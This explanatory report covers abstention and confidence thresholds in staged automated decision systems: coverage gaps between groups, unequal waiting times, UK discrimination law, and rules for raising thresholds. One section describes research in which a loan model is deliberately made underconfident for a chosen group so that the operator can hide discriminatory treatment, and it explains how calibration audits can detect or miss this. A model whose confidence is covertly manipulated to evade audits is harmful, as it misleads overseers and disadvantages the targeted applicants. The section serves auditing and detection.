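Changing the confidence score is less reliable. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images to descriptions. They measured the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus coverage for the group on which the system acts least often. On bird photographs, at a target coverage of 80%, a score based on the difference between the two best answers gave gaps of 13 to 22 percentage points. Using only the strength of the best answer reduced the gaps to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

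The same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points on a second collection, with everyday objects in six settings. For one of the models, adding random noise to the original score would have done at least as well. Noise evens out coverage by making the score less informative, so Sahoo and colleagues suggest using added noise as a minimum standard for any supposed improvement.

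A company therefore needs to measure both coverage and selective risk for each group, because a low error rate may only mean that the system abstains on most of the group's cases. Equal error rates also don't guarantee equal outcomes. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced errors but did not by itself reduce the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups.

The groups a company already records may not be the right ones to check. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as race, but from 61% to 92% across groups the researchers discovered from the data. Some of that difference may come from how common the illness was in each group. Clusters of mistakes in the audits can help a company find such groups, but each group needs enough audits of its own before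 its error rate is reliable.

### Longer waits for people with thin records

In a staged system, low coverage also means a longer wait. Suppose a lender's first attempt decides 60% of applications from people with long credit histories, but only 30% from people with short ones. Two days later, the second attempt decides half of the remaining applications in each group. A person decides the rest five days after the first attempt. The average wait is 1.4 days for people with long histories and about 2.5 days for people with short ones. If the second attempt decides only a quarter of the remaining applications from people with short histories, their average wait rises to about 3 days.

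*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstaining when confidence is low affects small groups more. It cites methods that balance abstention between groups, but says researchers usually check fairness only for broad categories, which can hide differences within them.

In the UK, unequal waits could also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that advise a person but withhold uncertain predictions. They argue that underrepresented borrowers are more likely to have incomplete records, and so to face manual review, longer processing and the varying judgment of individual loan officers. Under the Equality Act, withholding uncertain predictions can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that its rule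 is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Sargeant and colleagues think this would be hard if the lender hasn't considered alternatives. They suggest recalibration, separate thresholds for different groups, or showing the person the uncertain prediction with a warning. The last option preserves information, but they cite evidence that when lenders overrule a model, most of their decisions are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. It also wouldn't shorten the wait in a system where uncertain cases go into a queue, though asking every applicant for the missing documents at the start might.

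### Abstaining on purpose

An operator could also use abstention to hide discrimination. A lender could make its model uncertain about certain applicants and send them into a slow review that many will abandon, instead of refusing them. The lender's statistics would then show few refusals.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show that this is technically possible. They trained an existing model further to lower its confidence for a chosen group without changing its answers. In a test on loan data, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. They aimed for about 60% confidence in the right answer. Accuracy for this group stayed at about 94%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. But with a confidence threshold of 80%, the lender could send most of these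 people to review.

Calibration can reveal the manipulation, because the model is right much more often than its scores indicate. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an outside auditor test the model on a set of reference cases. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, shows that the scores come from the lender's real model without revealing the model. In the loan test, average calibration error rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but it was 11 points in the range of scores targeted by the manipulation, so the auditor has to check each range separately. The proof took 0.4 seconds per loan case but more than five minutes per photograph in a test with faces.

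The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. When the researchers removed these people from the reference data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so a poor result doesn't prove bad intent.

An operator of a staged system could also give some people a higher threshold, or never run their second attempt, without changing the scores. Checking the model's calibration wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor would also need the log of every attempt to compare how the system treated people with similar scores.

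### Raising a threshold or switching an attempt off

The company should decide before launch what will make it intervene and who may do so. Otherwise, staff may spend weeks arguing about whether a problem is serious while the system keeps acting. The following rules are a reasonable starting point for fault reports, although no study has tested them.

| What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|
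| A department returns three similar reports within a week | Sends reports like these to people until somebody has found the cause |
| Departments are about to merge, split or exchange work | Stops automatic routing to them on the day of the change, and corrects the old labels before retraining |
| Mistakes increase only just above the threshold | Raises the threshold |
| Mistakes increase at all levels of confidence | Switches the attempt off, then retrains and tests the model |
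| The second attempt exceeds its own error limit at every useful threshold | Switches off the second attempt and sends leftover cases straight to people |
| One group has a much higher selective risk | Sends that group's cases to people, and checks that they don't wait longer as a result |

The program's accuracy in each range of scores shows whether a higher threshold will help. Suppose the program is still right on 19 of 20 reports with a score of 0.95, but now on only 13 of 20 with a score of 0.85. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 will stop it from routing the less accurate group. If it is right on only 13 of 20 in both groups, the program will make fewer mistakes at the higher threshold only because it routes fewer reports.

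Training another model to predict which cases the program will get wrong may not solve this. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* tested the idea on film ratings. The second model's AUC (0.5 is no better than chance) fell from about 0.71 on the training data to 0.61–0.62 on newer or unfamiliar cases.

A company can raise a threshold on fairly weak evidence, because it can calculate the extra work. If coordinators get 20 more reports a day and each takes 12 minutes, that adds 240 minutes of work a day. Lowering a threshold should require a new test, because the company can't know how much harm the additional mistakes cause until people have resolved the cases. The company also needs enough coordinators on call for the day it switches an attempt off, or the reports will wait in the coordinators' queue instead.

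Changing the first attempt also changes which reports reach the second. If the company switches off the first attempt, the second will receive the easy reports too, so its error rate will probably fall even if it is no better at the hard ones. The company should keep scoring new reports with the first attempt without acting on the scores. It can then still measure the second attempt on the reports that the first would have left undecided, and see when the first is accurate enough to switch back on.
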